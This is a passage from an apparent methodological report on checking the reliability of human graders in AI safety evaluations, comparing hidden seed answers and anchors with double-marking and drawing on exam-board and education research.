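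Checking starts when live grading starts. According to Rhead and colleagues, seeds typically make up about 5% of the work an examiner receives, and they arrive at unpredictable times. The candidate gets the definitive mark regardless of the mark the examiner gives. If the examiner's mark is within a set tolerance of the definitive mark, the examiner carries on. Otherwise the board may offer guidance, require retraining or stop the examiner from marking.

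The same anchor can't be used for long both to train graders and to check them. Once graders have discussed an answer and read its mark, their score on it no longer shows how they would have graded it unaided. The organiser therefore has to divide the anchors between the two uses before training begins. Each use also needs its own evidence, because seeds may reveal a severe grader very reliably even if graders learn nothing from studying anchors.

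### How much a few seeds can show

When a grader scores a seed, the definitive mark takes the place of quality in the measurement equation. If the definitive mark is correct, the equation rearranges to:

definitive mark − grader's score = severity − random error

Since averaging shrinks random error but not severity, the average difference over several seeds estimates the grader's severity, with this standard error:

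standard error = standard deviation of random error / √(number of seeds)

If the ten graders in the running example split the 1,000 answers evenly, each grades 100 and, at a seeding rate of 5%, sees 5 seeds. The standard error of a grader's estimated severity is then 1.0 / √5, or about 0.45 marks. That is about three quarters of the severity itself, which is typically 0.6 marks.

The table illustrates this for an organiser who flags any grader whose average difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This rule wrongly flags 1 in 20 graders who are neither severe nor lenient.

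| Seeds per grader | Standard error (marks) | Average difference needed for a flag | Chance of flagging a grader 0.6 marks off | Chance of flagging a grader 1.2 marks off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 47% | 97% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With 5 seeds, a grader who is 0.6 marks too severe goes unnoticed almost three times in four, and all 100 answers they mark score too low. Even if none of the ten graders were too severe or too lenient, there would be a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

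Twenty-five seeds would be enough for most purposes, but at a rate of 5% a grader has to grade 500 answers to see that many. A smaller project could add 25 seeds to each grader's 100 answers, so that a fifth of the answers they grade are checks. It could also count the qualifying test. Ten anchors from the test and 5 later seeds reduce the standard error to 0.26, although graders know they are being tested in the qualifying round and may take unusual care.

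Exam boards mostly avoid this problem because each examiner marks so much. The 2017 data contain about 16.2 million marks on seeds from 453 exam papers and other components, or roughly 36,000 per component. Suto, Greatorex and Nádas (2009), in *Thinking about making the right mark*, note that a marking team may have more than a hundred examiners. Even in a team of 100, each examiner would have about 360 seed marks, enough to estimate severity about eight times as precisely as 5 seeds do. Most of these marks are on single questions, so an examiner who is severe on only one question would be harder to find. A safety evaluation that uses the same 5% seeding rate but has each grader mark far fewer items gets much less protection.

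A tolerance applies to each seed separately, unlike an average. The next table is for a grader who grades 5 seeds with a tolerance of 2 marks, again assuming bell-shaped errors and ignoring rounding.

| Grader | At least one seed outside the tolerance | At least two outside |
|---|---|---|
| No severity, ordinary random error (1.0) | 21% | 2% |
| 0.6 marks too severe, ordinary random error | 36% | 6% |
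| No severity, double the random error (2.0) | 85% | 51% |

The tolerance is quite good at catching an erratic grader and poor at catching a severe one, whose marks are all slightly wrong but seldom very wrong. Retraining graders after a single breach would also mean retraining about a fifth of the sound ones. It seems sensible to treat a breach as a reason to talk to the grader, and to look at the average difference as well.

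The standard errors so far leave out any error in the definitive marks. If a senior grader is worth 2.5 ordinary ones, as supposed in the previous section, the senior's error variance is 0.54. If that splits in the same proportions as an ordinary grader's, 0.40 is random error and 0.14 is severity. When one senior sets all the definitive marks, the random part raises the standard error for 5 seeds from 0.45 to 0.53. The senior's own severity, typically about 0.38 marks, becomes part of the standard, and more seeds marked by the same senior will never reveal it. Averaging three seniors' blind scores would reduce the typical severity in the standard to about 0.22 marks.

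Whether graders should all mark the same seeds depends on the comparison. If they do, the senior's random mistakes affect every grader equally and cancel when the organiser compares one grader with another. But the mistakes don't cancel when the organiser checks whether the team as a whole is lenient, and with 5 shared seeds they would typically shift the result by 0.28 marks. Giving graders different seeds reduces that shift by averaging the mistakes over more seeds.

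Exam boards have enough data to check whether a whole team of examiners is too severe or too lenient. Rhead and colleagues tabulate about 2.2 million marks on physics seeds from 2015. Almost 95% matched the definitive mark exactly, while 2.7% were too low and 2.6% too high, so the examiners were neither severe nor lenient overall by their seniors' standard. Most of these questions were short and had fairly objective answers, so the same level of agreement is unlikely on long free text.

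### Whether studying anchors improves marking

Baird, Greatorex and Bell published two experiments on this in 2004. *Tools for the trade* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) gives an earlier account of both.

The first involved English examiners for the GCSE, an exam for 16-year-olds. Their mark scheme divided the scale into bands and described the work that belonged in each. One group of examiners received no example scripts, another received scripts from the middle of each band, and a third scripts from the bottom of each band. The examples came with the principal examiner's reasons. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their marks were from the principal examiner's.

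However, examiners who had seen mid-band scripts marked more strictly than the other two groups. This is compatible with equal accuracy, because a group that is 0.3 marks too strict is as far from the right mark as one 0.3 marks too lenient. Perhaps these examiners compared each answer with the mid-band example and put it in the band below if it fell short, but the experiment didn't test this.

In the second experiment, history examiners marked a sample of scripts and then divided into three groups. One group attended a meeting where the principal examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme, another met and decided by consensus, and the third did not meet. Afterwards, the level of agreement within each group was about the same. According to the abstract that AQA publishes, all the history examiners had example scripts, so the experiment tested the effect of discussing anchors, not of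 having them. The abstract concludes that neither example scripts nor discussion improved reliability.

These discouraging results don't show that anchors are useless. The history examiners had marked a sister paper that summer, so they may already have shared most of the understanding they could gain from a meeting. The experiment had only 45 assistant examiners in three groups, so a modest gain could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. The examiners valued the training, though this isn't evidence that it improved their marking. The 35 who answered a questionnaire rated the usefulness of example scripts at 5.4 on average and meetings at 6.25, on a scale from 1 to 7.

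Greatorex and Bell's 2008 experiment compared ways of training examiners. In it, 29 experienced examiners marked 23 biology scripts before training and 23 similar ones afterwards. Each examiner received training twice, each time in one of three forms: a meeting, personal feedback, or a set of scripts with the senior examiner's marks and written reasons. The set of scripts is the closest of the three to a set of open anchors. Suto and colleagues reanalysed the results question by question. Before training, every group matched the senior examiner's mark 74% of the time. Afterwards, examiners who had a meeting and personal feedback matched it 80% of the time, and those who received only the written material, twice, matched it 77% of the time. The differences in improvement between groups were not statistically significant.

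A rise of 3 to 6 percentage points is useful if the training caused it. But every group was trained, so practice may account for some or all of the rise.

A later Cambridge experiment tested whether examiners need to meet. Its 24 psychology examiners, half new to examining, worked through practice sets of 5, 5 and 10 answers to each question. Half attended a meeting about the second set, while the others read the senior examiners' marks and explanations on their own. In almost every comparison, examiners' marks were closer to the senior examiners' after training, with or without the meeting. The exception was a four-mark question on which training made marking less accurate. The meeting helped very slightly on two-mark questions, but new examiners improved more on essays without it.

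The training also improved marking on similar questions that it had not covered, so evaluation organisers may not need a separate teaching set for every question. However, the essays in this experiment were highly structured and factual, with a prescriptive mark scheme, and again every group received some training.

Experience seems to matter more than the form of the training. Suto and colleagues also studied 24 people marking mathematics or physics. Half were experienced examiners, and half were graduates in the subject who had never taught or marked. All attended a meeting of five to six hours. The table gives the share of marks that exactly matched the principal examiner's.

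| Markers | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, experienced | 90% | 89% |
| Mathematics, graduates | 84% | 88% |
| Physics, experienced | 83% | 85% |
| Physics, graduates | 76% | 84% |

The graduates nearly caught up with the experienced examiners, who had little left to gain. Graders in safety evaluations often have a PhD in the subject but little practice in applying a rubric. In that respect they are more like the graduates, so the disappointing results with experienced examiners may understate how much anchors can help these graders.

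Practice might also explain some of the graduates' gain. The consultancy AlphaPlus reviewed the wider literature in *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014). It found 115 potentially useful articles, analysed 76 closely, and judged the evidence on which features of training improve accuracy to be "neither coherent nor strong".

Better evidence comes from a study in which graders kept the anchors beside them as they worked. Bouwer and colleagues randomly assigned 36 university students, who received no training, to one of three ways of scoring pupils' letters. Eleven gave each letter a mark out of 10 on general impression, with a list of criteria in mind. Twelve compared each letter with the five anchors, which had scores from 70 to 130 and short explanations. Thirteen ticked off 15 features on a checklist. Consistent differences between raters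 accounted for 35% of the variation in scores in the general impression group, but only 8% in each of the other two groups.

Oddly, the reliability of a single rater did not differ significantly between the methods. For one writing task it was 0.48 with general impressions and 0.64 with anchors, and for the other it was 0.60 with general impressions and 0.48 with anchors. This is probably because Bouwer and colleagues measured reliability with a statistic that ignores consistent differences in how severely raters mark and reflects only whether they put the letters in a similar order.

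Their figures can be used to roughly separate severity from random error. With general impressions, severity produced about as much variance as real differences between letters. With anchors, it produced about 16% as much. Random error, measured in the same way, fell only from 79% to 69%. So the anchors seem to have given raters a common standard without making them much more consistent. These numbers are approximate because there were so few raters, and the checklist did equally well. But averaging over many answers can't remove differences in severity, so this result is valuable for anyone comparing models.

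Graders may not need to repeat the exercise every day. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, studied 46 experienced raters of essays for a US graduate admissions test. These raters normally take a calibration test on pre-scored essays before scoring. In the experiment, each rater scored up to 630 essays, and the effect of calibrating on the first day lasted at least three scoring days. However, Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, linked longer gaps between sessions to lower accuracy.

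### When the choice of anchors changes the standard

If anchors can move a whole group's marks, whoever picks them partly decides what the rubric means. Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2003), in *Operationalizing the Rubric*, tested this with writing by 669 American pupils in grades 3, 5 and 8. All the raters used the same rubric, but some had anchors from a single grade and others had anchors from several grades. They found that the assessed quality of the writing depended on which anchors defined the rubric.

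*The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) reports a comparison of the same kind, in which both the level of the scores and the rank order of the writing changed. The change in rank order is more worrying, because if new anchors only lowered every score by half a mark, an evaluator could add the half mark back, but no such adjustment can restore the original order. Different people scored under the two conditions, so differences between the raters might explain part of the result. The 2009 paper attributes the result to the anchors rather than to a difference in overall severity, but calls this a presumption.

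The equivalent choice in a safety evaluation is between anchors from one model and anchors from many. If all the anchors come from weak models, the best of them may be only moderately useful to someone planning an attack. Graders who learn to score that anchor as a 9 will give 9s to other moderately useful answers, even if the rubric's wording stays the same, and will have no suitable score left for a much better answer.

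Anchors should also resemble the material that graders will find difficult. AlphaPlus describes a study by Xi and Mollaun of a spoken English test whose raters spoke English and at least one Indian language. One group trained on the usual recordings, and another on a set with more speakers of Indian languages. The second group's marking improved significantly. This suggests taking anchors from each language in a multilingual evaluation, instead of training all graders on English.

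In a second experiment by Bouwer and colleagues, ten raters used anchors from one persuasive letter-writing task to score letters from another, and agreed as well as they had on the original task. When scoring letters of advice, both groups of raters agreed less, though significantly so in only one group. A set of anchors for laboratory plans might therefore work for several kinds of experiment, but probably not for a different kind of text, such as propaganda. All the raters scored the letters of advice last, so tiredness may have contributed to the fall in agreement.

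### How anchors fail

The worst failure is a wrong definitive mark on an anchor, because it affects every grader who scores that anchor, whereas a senior grader's mistake in double-marking affects only one answer. If one of a grader's 5 anchors has a definitive mark that is 2 marks too high, the grader looks 0.4 marks more severe on average than they are. A grader who scored the anchor correctly may have to retrain, and would then learn the mistake.

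One warning sign that Rhead and colleagues mention is a difference between a seed's definitive mark and the mark examiners most often give it. This check works even in a small team. In the running example, the average of ten graders' scores on an anchor is typically within about 0.4 marks of its true quality, so a definitive mark that differs from that average by a full mark is worth rechecking.

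The majority may still be wrong. Ten graders who all accepted a generic vector, as AISI's autograder did in the petunia case, would have outvoted an expert who was following the rubric. The seniors should reread the answer with the rubric beside them. If they adopt the team's average whenever there is a conflict, the anchors lose their main advantage over double-marking, which is that they can reveal a mistake the whole team shares.

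Seeds that are too easy make the team look better than it is. Rhead and colleagues suggest that when examiners agree perfectly on a seed for a question worth many marks, the answer may just be blank. Suppose 3 of a grader's 5 seeds are plain refusals that everybody scores 0. If the grader is 0.6 marks too severe on the other two, the average difference across all five is only 0.24. Senior graders agree most readily on easy answers, so a rule that admits only anchors with full agreement will fill the set with easy seeds. Conversely, too many unusually difficult seeds make ordinary marking look worse than it is.

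The temptation to choose simpler seeds grows if others judge the organisation by its results on them. Ofqual has considered using this data to set minimum levels of marking consistency, and Rhead and colleagues caution that such thresholds must not compromise the live monitoring. An exam board could quickly improve its figures by choosing simpler seeds, and an AI developer that reports how well its graders match their anchors could do the same by choosing simpler anchors.

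A grader may also remember a seed. Examiners who helped to set the definitive marks are sometimes given the same seeds later, and others may see a seed again after receiving feedback that includes its mark. Their agreement then shows memory rather than judgement. The risk is greater in a small evaluation, where an organiser may reuse the same 25 anchors for every new model. Graders can also recognise seeds by their appearance, for example if they are the only answers with an older model's formatting. Replacing some seeds regularly helps, although each new anchor takes senior graders' time.

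Finally, the seeds may not cover the part of the scale where the errors are. Rhead and colleagues describe a ten-mark question whose seeds all have marks from 3 to 7. The grader in the earlier example, who halves every distance from the midpoint, gives a 6 to the seed worth 7 and a 4 to the seed worth 3. The grader is never more than one mark off on a seed, and the errors cancel in the average. The grader therefore passes easily and keeps giving the most dangerous answers marks that are too low.

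A grader who wants to match definitive marks has much the same incentive to stay near the middle as one who wants to match a partner. Seeds worth 1 and 9 would reveal this, because the grader would give them 3 and 7. The organiser should check the errors on high and low seeds separately, since they cancel in the overall average.

### Gold questions and errors in gold labels

Organisers of data labelling for machine learning often use a similar check. They hide "gold" questions, which have known answers, among a worker's ordinary tasks and drop workers who get too many wrong. Gold questions are effectively seeds, and they are also unreliable in small numbers. With 5 gold questions, a worker who is right 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of answering them all correctly, and a worker who is right 90% of the time has about a two in five chance of getting at least one wrong.

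Errors in the gold answers can put less accurate workers ahead of more accurate ones. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a worker who makes no mistakes scores 95%, while one who makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote the answers can score 100%.

Something similar can happen when the worker is a model. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examined ratings of the quality of classroom teaching, a task on which even expert humans had very low reliability. By the usual measures, one family of language models performed at a state-of-the-art and sometimes "super-human" level. Hardy then used methods that allow for unreliable labels and found faults in both the models and the labels that the usual measures had hidden. The models relied on spurious correlations, and both models and humans showed racial biases.

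Hardy's result is directly relevant to autograders. An autograder tuned on a set of anchors can learn the errors in their definitive marks, and if it is then tested on more anchors from the same seniors, those errors will be counted as correct. It would be fairer to test it against scores from experts who had no part in setting the anchors.

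## Studies that set the two methods side by side

Researchers have mostly studied double-marking and anchors separately. No published experiment appears to compare graders of model outputs who double-mark with graders who use anchors. Education research offers a review, a simulation, and a study in which an exam board checked examiners in two ways at once.

### A review from medical education

Zahra, Robinson and colleagues (2016), in *Rigour in moderation processes is more important than the choice of method*, reviewed double-marking and benchmarking in medical schools. They use "benchmarking" to mean that all assessors mark the same selection of work, compare their marks and agree on how to apply the criteria. This is closest to training with open anchors, because it need not involve hidden seeds or marks that seniors set in advance. The table condenses their lists of advantages and disadvantages.

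| Method | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | All assessors can discuss the sample and the criteria in detail. Each can compare marks with many colleagues and learn from their reasons. It works even if only one person is an expert in the subject. | The sample may not represent the rest of the work, and agreement on it may not carry over. Students may think it less fair. |
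| Double-marking | Students get twice the feedback. It may reduce the effect of bias, and seem fairer, where work can't be made anonymous. Assessors see a wider range of work. | It doubles the marking and may delay results. Disagreements may require more assessors. Only the pair discusses the criteria, and the senior partner may dominate. Keeping marks hidden takes organising. |

Feedback and students' sense of fairness hardly matter when a model wrote the answers. The lists also omit arguably the main advantage of double-marking, that averaging two marks reduces the random error in each final mark. Zahra and colleagues distrust averages because an average may not fit the written description of the grade it produces. If one grader gives a laboratory plan a 2 and another gives it an 8, the average of 5 puts it at the threshold for a feasible plan, though neither grader thought it was borderline.

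The review judges benchmarking to be the more efficient use of staff time, provided the sample is suitable. It cites Ofqual's finding that double-marking brings only small gains, but notes that Ofqual did not compare it with other kinds of moderation. Benchmarking clearly takes less staff time, but whether it is more efficient also depends on how much it improves the marks, which the review does not estimate.

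The review mainly claims that careful execution matters more than the choice of method, but much of its evidence concerns the design of assessments. For example, Baume, Yorke and Coffey found in 2004 that assessors of portfolios agreed exactly in 60% of comparisons of separate elements, but in only 39% of those of overall results. This is a good reason to score elements separately, but it isn't evidence about either method of moderation. To support the claim, researchers would have to run both methods carefully and carelessly, and find that care made more difference than the method. Zahra and colleagues say they know of no empirical work on how the variants of either method affect reliability. The claim is therefore a reasonable opinion, but the lack of evidence is equally compatible with the choice of method mattering a great deal.

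A better argument in the review is that the two categories overlap. When different pairs of markers grade different batches, double-marking shares some of benchmarking's weaknesses. A school can also benchmark first and then double-mark only the failing and excellent work. Either method, done carefully, may well work better than the other done carelessly.

But the two methods correct different errors, so no amount of care makes them interchangeable. Suppose the organiser in the running example uses 25 anchors with correct definitive marks to estimate each grader's severity, then subtracts it from that grader's scores. This reduces the error variance of a single score from 1.36 to about 1.04. Averaging two graders reduces it to 0.68, so double-marking is better for judging a single answer. Anchors are better for comparing model A with model B when different graders score each model. Using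 a pair of graders for each model reduces the typical gap due to severity from 0.85 marks to 0.60, while correcting single graders with 25 shared anchors reduces it to 0.28.

### Seeds against pairs in a simulation

The exam board AQA had already compared the two methods directly, though Zahra and colleagues don't mention it. In *Identifying Errant Markers*, Pinot de Moira (2010) simulated examiners who each marked 500 answers to a 27-mark English essay question. The simulation drew their errors from real differences between examiners' marks and a senior examiner's. It then checked a sample of each examiner's work, either with hidden seeds or against a second examiner who marked blind. The table gives the results for a 5% sample, where three marks outside the tolerance were enough to flag an examiner.

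| Check | Tolerance (marks) | Checks outside the tolerance | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 4 | 22% | 97% |
| Seeds | 6 | 7% | 15% |
| Pairs | 4 | 37% | nearly 100% |
| Pairs | 6 | 20% | 94% |
| Pairs | 8 | 9% | 42% |

When both methods use the same tolerance, double-marking flags more examiners, and Pinot de Moira concludes that it is more likely to identify an errant one. She also points out that the result reverses if the tolerance for double-marking is doubled to allow for the possibility that two peers differ more from each other than from the correct mark.

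Neither comparison seems quite fair. The difference between two examiners' marks includes both of their errors, so if these are independent, it is typically about 1.4 times as large as one examiner's difference from a correct mark. The closest match to that ratio in the table is a tolerance of 4 for seeds and 6 for pairs, where the chances of a flag are almost equal, at 97% and 94%, so most of the apparent advantage of either method comes from the tolerance.

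The simulation also drew all the examiners' errors from the same distribution, so none was really worse than the others. The figures therefore measure how strict each check is, but can't measure how well it separates good examiners from bad ones.

Another of Pinot de Moira's results is more useful for choosing between the methods. With a tolerance of 2 marks, pairs of examiners agreed on 38% of the items, but in nearly a third of those cases the examiner's mark was more than 2 marks from the senior examiner's. The simulation drew the two examiners' errors independently, so real examiners who share a misreading of the rubric would probably do worse.

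Pinot de Moira concludes that checking a sample by either method does little to improve the marks directly, but helps find examiners who need retraining.

### Two checks on the same examiners

*Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* (Baird, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to a direct test with real examiners. The study used AQA's records for 22 A-level papers (exams usually taken at 18) from 2003. The 567 examiners worked in 110 teams of about five, and each team discussed the mark scheme with its supervisor on a training day. AQA then checked ten scripts from each examiner, using one method for five of them and a second method for the other five.

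Every examiner on the paper marked photocopies of five of the scripts. The principal examiner had set the correct marks for these and agreed them with the supervisors. The five scripts were anchors but not seeds, because the examiners knew they were a check.

The examiner chose the other five from their own allocation, and the supervisor re-marked them with the examiner's marks visible. This is more like hierarchical double-marking of a sample than blind marking by two equals. The study therefore compares two ways of judging examiners and can't show which method produces better final marks.

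| | Principal examiner's marks | Supervisor's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the correct mark (% of maximum) | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Share of variation between teams | 16% | 8% |
| Share of variation between examiners in a team | 6% | 12% |

On 17 of the 22 papers, examiners looked more accurate when their supervisor decided the correct mark than when the principal examiner did. On one history paper, examiners' marks differed from their supervisors' by an average of 4.8% and from the principal examiner's by 8.5%. Baird and colleagues attribute this to supervisors seeing the original marks. In earlier studies, seeing the first mark also pulled second marks towards it.

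The last two rows divide up the variation in the size of these differences, after allowing for the type of mark scheme. Most of the remaining variation was specific to the combination of examiner and script. Teams differed more from each other than examiners did within a team when judged by the principal examiner's marks, but less when judged by the supervisors' marks.

Baird and colleagues conclude that the discussions on the training day gave teams their own standards, even though every team could see the principal examiner's marks. This is hard for a supervisor to notice. If a team leader in a safety evaluation accepts a generic vector in laboratory plans and teaches five graders to do the same, the leader's re-marks will match theirs and the whole team will look accurate. Hiding the graders' scores from the leader wouldn't help, because the leader would make the same mistake without seeing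 them. An anchor marked by someone outside the team would reveal the error in all five graders' marks.

The choice of who defines the correct score also affected which examiners looked accurate. Examiners' accuracy under the two systems correlated at 0.60, and teams' accuracy at 0.41. These figures come from a statistical model that allows for random error, so the small number of scripts doesn't fully explain why they are so low. An organiser who dismissed the least accurate graders would dismiss some different people depending on the system used.

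Baird and colleagues say that supervisors underestimate the differences between teams and overestimate those between individuals. Their claim assumes that the principal examiner's marks are correct, which is open to doubt. According to *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, the reasons for making one person the final judge are "mainly practical". Ofqual notes that double-marking allows for legitimate disagreement between examiners. Even so, a model's score shouldn't depend on which team graded it, so differences between teams are a problem whoever is right.

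Differences between the two sets of scripts may explain some of the results. The principal examiner chose photocopied scripts that would be good for training, while examiners chose their own five and may have avoided awkward ones. If some did this more than others, they would look more accurate than their colleagues, which could inflate the 12%. The study measured only the size of the marking differences, so it can't show whether a team was severe or lenient. The comparison would have been cleaner if supervisors had re-marked the shared scripts blind.

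### Removing graders, training them, or doing less

Some research suggests that neither method is the main way to improve grading. Newble and colleagues studied examiners of medical students' clinical skills in 1980. According to Zahra and colleagues' summary, removing the most variable examiners improved reliability substantially, while training was unnecessary for consistent examiners and had no effect on inconsistent ones.

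If one of the ten graders in the running example has random error with a standard deviation of 2.0 instead of 1.0, the average error variance across the team is 1.66. Removing that grader brings it back to 1.36, and the other nine each have to grade only about 11 more answers. This is a smaller improvement than double-marking everything would bring, but it takes little extra work once the organiser knows whom to remove. Identifying that grader requires anchors or double-marking, so Newble's result partly supports using them as checks. The organiser should measure the improvement on new answers, because removing whoever disagreed most will raise agreement on the old ones even if the disagreement was bad luck.

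In a study of Australian accounting lecturers by O'Connell and colleagues (2015), training workshops before marking appeared to narrow the spread of marks significantly. Hancock, Freeman and colleagues (2015) describe the workshops in *Achievement Matters*, their final report on the wider project. Participants first judged samples of student work alone and anonymously. They then discussed their judgments in groups of four or five until each group agreed, settled the differences between groups, and repeated the process with new samples.

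In one of the project's studies, the standard deviation of participants' marks for the same work fell by 50% after a workshop. The marks of a control group that did not attend showed no significant change. An evaluator would need four graders per answer to halve the spread by averaging independent scores.

The workshops may be less efficient than this suggests, because participants could have remembered what their group decided about particular pieces of work. A narrower spread also doesn't mean the marks are more correct. Hancock and colleagues found evidence that the shared standard slipped in the weeks after a workshop, so they moved the live reviews to the day after the workshop.

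The experiments with exam boards' examiners found much smaller benefits from meetings, or none, possibly because those examiners were already used to a common mark scheme. The accounting lecturers began with very different ideas of good written communication, and needed three workshops before they reviewed live work on it. A new team of safety graders may be more like the lecturers. Even after the workshops, Hancock and colleagues used two external reviewers for live work, and a third if the two disagreed.

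Bloxham (2009), in *Marking and moderation in the UK*, argues that moderation in universities takes a great deal of work and adds little to accuracy or reliability. Her best argument is that even a large change to one mark barely affects a student's degree average. If the average is 57%, raising one intermediate-level assignment from 52% to 100% lifts it only to 58.2%, and moderation rarely changes a mark by nearly that much.

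This works for degrees because the average combines many assignments marked by several people. It works equally well for a model's average score over many answers if the organiser spreads them among many graders. It fails if one grader scores everything, and it gives no protection where a single dangerous answer matters. Bloxham would keep some moderation for failing work, new kinds of assignment and new markers.

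She also acknowledges a lack of published studies on how well second marking works, so her broader claim has the same weakness as the one in Zahra and colleagues' review. Her less laborious suggestions are still sensible. One is to discuss a sample before marking, which she thinks may build a shared understanding better than second marking does. Another is to investigate tutors whose marks have an unusual average or spread. An evaluation organiser who assigns answers to graders at random can do this without any extra grading.

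### More recent guidance and data labelling

Some institutions now use both methods. The University of Oxford's *Guidance on Moderated Marking* (2025) requires all markers to calibrate on shared samples before they start, even if two people will then mark every piece of work blind. Markers typically score at least three samples and submit their marks anonymously before discussing them. This is a policy, not a test of whether combining the methods works better.

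Advice on data labelling also covers both methods without comparing them. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) lists both gold tasks and having several people label the same item. It recommends gold tasks for training people on objective work with strictly defined answers, but warns that preparing enough varied examples takes a lot of time.

The nearest recent comparison is *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a mathematical study of annotators who choose the better of two model responses. It compares two checks on annotators, whether they agree with an expert and whether they agree with themselves when shown the same item again. Self-consistency can be the better check when people are almost evenly split between the responses, because the expert's choice is then close to random and matching it is little evidence of an annotator's care. Self-consistency differs from double-marking,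 though, because the same person makes both judgements and any severity in the first is repeated in the second.

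## When the rubric is vague

The measurement equation assumes that each output has one correct score under the rubric. When the wording is vague, two careful graders can give the same output different scores because they understand a word differently. Double-marking and anchors both help with these differences in interpretation, but either can also hide them.

### One answer, two readings

Suppose the rubric in the running example reserves scores of 5 or more for answers that give "meaningful practical help with a harmful request". A model declines to write out a dangerous procedure, but explains in general terms why beginners usually fail at it and what they should learn first. Graders could reasonably read "meaningful" in two ways. Five of the ten take it to mean help that the person could not easily have found elsewhere, and would give the answer a 3 because everything in it is in textbooks.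 The other five count anything that brings the person closer to the goal, and would give it a 7.

Ten graders can form 45 pairs, and 25 of those combine one grader from each camp. Double-marking therefore has a 56% chance of exposing the ambiguity, as a gap of about 4 marks. In the other 44% of pairs, the two graders share a reading and nobody notices a problem. When a gap does appear, averaging replaces it with a 5, a score that neither camp would give and whose description in the rubric may not fit the answer. More graders don't help, since the average of all ten is also 5. An adjudicator at least has to choose a reading, but the choice settles only one answer unless the adjudicator writes down the reason and everybody applies it from then on.

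With anchors, the senior graders might give this answer a definitive mark of 3 and add a note that textbook information doesn't count as meaningful help. Everyone who studies the anchor will then give similar answers a 3. Courts settle unclear laws by precedent in the same way, with similar drawbacks. If a single senior grader set the mark, that person's reading of the rubric becomes policy for the whole evaluation. Graders who read it the other way will look lenient, even though the high agreement that follows isn't evidence that the senior grader's reading was better.

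An anchor also covers only cases that resemble it. The next answer might gather twenty facts from twenty textbooks and put them in the right order. Each fact is public, but the collection could save someone months of work. Some graders will apply the anchor and give the answer a 3, while others will decide that the anchor covers a different kind of case.

### How much the wording matters

In *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, Bramley (2009) compared about 114,000 marks from 38 exams with the marks that team leaders gave the same answers. The median rate of exact agreement was around 99% on one-mark questions and fell as questions carried more marks.

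Bramley then compared questions worth similar numbers of marks. For an "objective" question, the mark scheme gives the only acceptable answer. For a "points-based" question, it lists the points that earn credit, and the examiner has to recognise them in the candidate's own words.

| Feature of the mark scheme | Exact agreement |
|---|---|
| Objective instead of points-based | About 3 percentage points higher on 1-mark questions, and about 10 higher on those worth 5 to 9 |
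| More creditable points than marks available | About 4 points lower on 1- and 2-mark questions, and lower still on longer ones |
| Notes on acceptable variants and exceptions | Mostly 2 to 3 points higher on points-based questions, slightly lower on objective ones |
| List of wrong answers to reject | Lower on objective questions and on short points-based ones |

These are only associations, and exam setters may well add lists of wrong answers to questions that were already causing trouble. But Bramley offers a plausible explanation for the mixed effect of notes: they help an examiner who has to weigh up an answer and distract one who is scanning for a single word. If that is right, detailed notes should help graders of laboratory plans more than people who only label refusals.

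Changes that increase agreement can also make an assessment less valid. If a question asks for two of the three types of rock, ruling one type out would help examiners agree, but it would be unfair to a pupil who knew only that type and one other. Similarly, a safety rubric that accepted only one way of completing a step would be easy to apply, but it would give no credit to plans that worked another way.

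Long answers usually need a levels-based rubric, which describes several standards of answer so that the grader can choose the best fit. These rubrics tend to rely on words such as "detailed" and "good". *An experimental investigation of the effects of mark scheme features* (Child, Munro and Benton, 2015) cites research by Johnson in which people assessing portfolios had different ideas of what made a description "detailed" or "basic".

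Replacing vague words in a rubric can improve agreement between graders. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric that Leacock, Gonzalez and Conarroe revised in 2014. The original gave a score of 3 for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that "clearly support" the argument. The revision replaced these criteria with the required concept and two supporting details. NCIEA credits changes of this kind with improving agreement by up to 30%, without making the scores less valid.

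"Up to" means this was the best result, so a typical gain would be smaller. The new wording also no longer requires accuracy, which would be a serious loss in a rubric for laboratory plans. An evaluator could likewise replace "meaningful practical help" with "at least two correct steps that standard textbooks leave out". The ten graders would agree more often, but an answer that supplied only one step, even a decisive one, would no longer qualify.

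Changing only the layout seems to achieve less. Child and colleagues had 20 examiners mark 150 English scripts, each with answers to two questions. Half used the original mark scheme. The other half used a version with the same content on a single page, with key terms in bold and guidance next to the levels it explained. Reliability improved for one question but not the other.

The examiners with the new layout also used a wider range of marks, which helps to explain the improvement. Spreading out the same judgements would have increased their errors in proportion and left reliability unchanged, so they were probably distinguishing better between scripts. With only ten examiners in each group, some of the difference may come from who was in which group.

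Another option is to divide a broad judgement into parts. In *What is happening when we assess*, Baume, Yorke and Coffey (2004) had ten assessors grade two portfolios each, and each portfolio had 75 elements. Exact agreement was 60% for separate elements and 39% for overall outcomes. Agreement on outcomes rises to 80% when Zahra and colleagues, who cite the study, count outcomes within one grade of each other as a match.

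Some of the gap between 60% and 39% is arithmetic. If assessors agree on each element 60% of the time and the elements are independent, they will agree on any two elements only 36% of the time. Separate scores therefore don't guarantee a matching total, but they show where graders disagree. In the running example, one score for "not in textbooks" and another for "brings the person closer to the goal" would replace a puzzling 4-mark gap with two questions that most graders could answer the same way, though somebody would still have to decide how to combine the scores.

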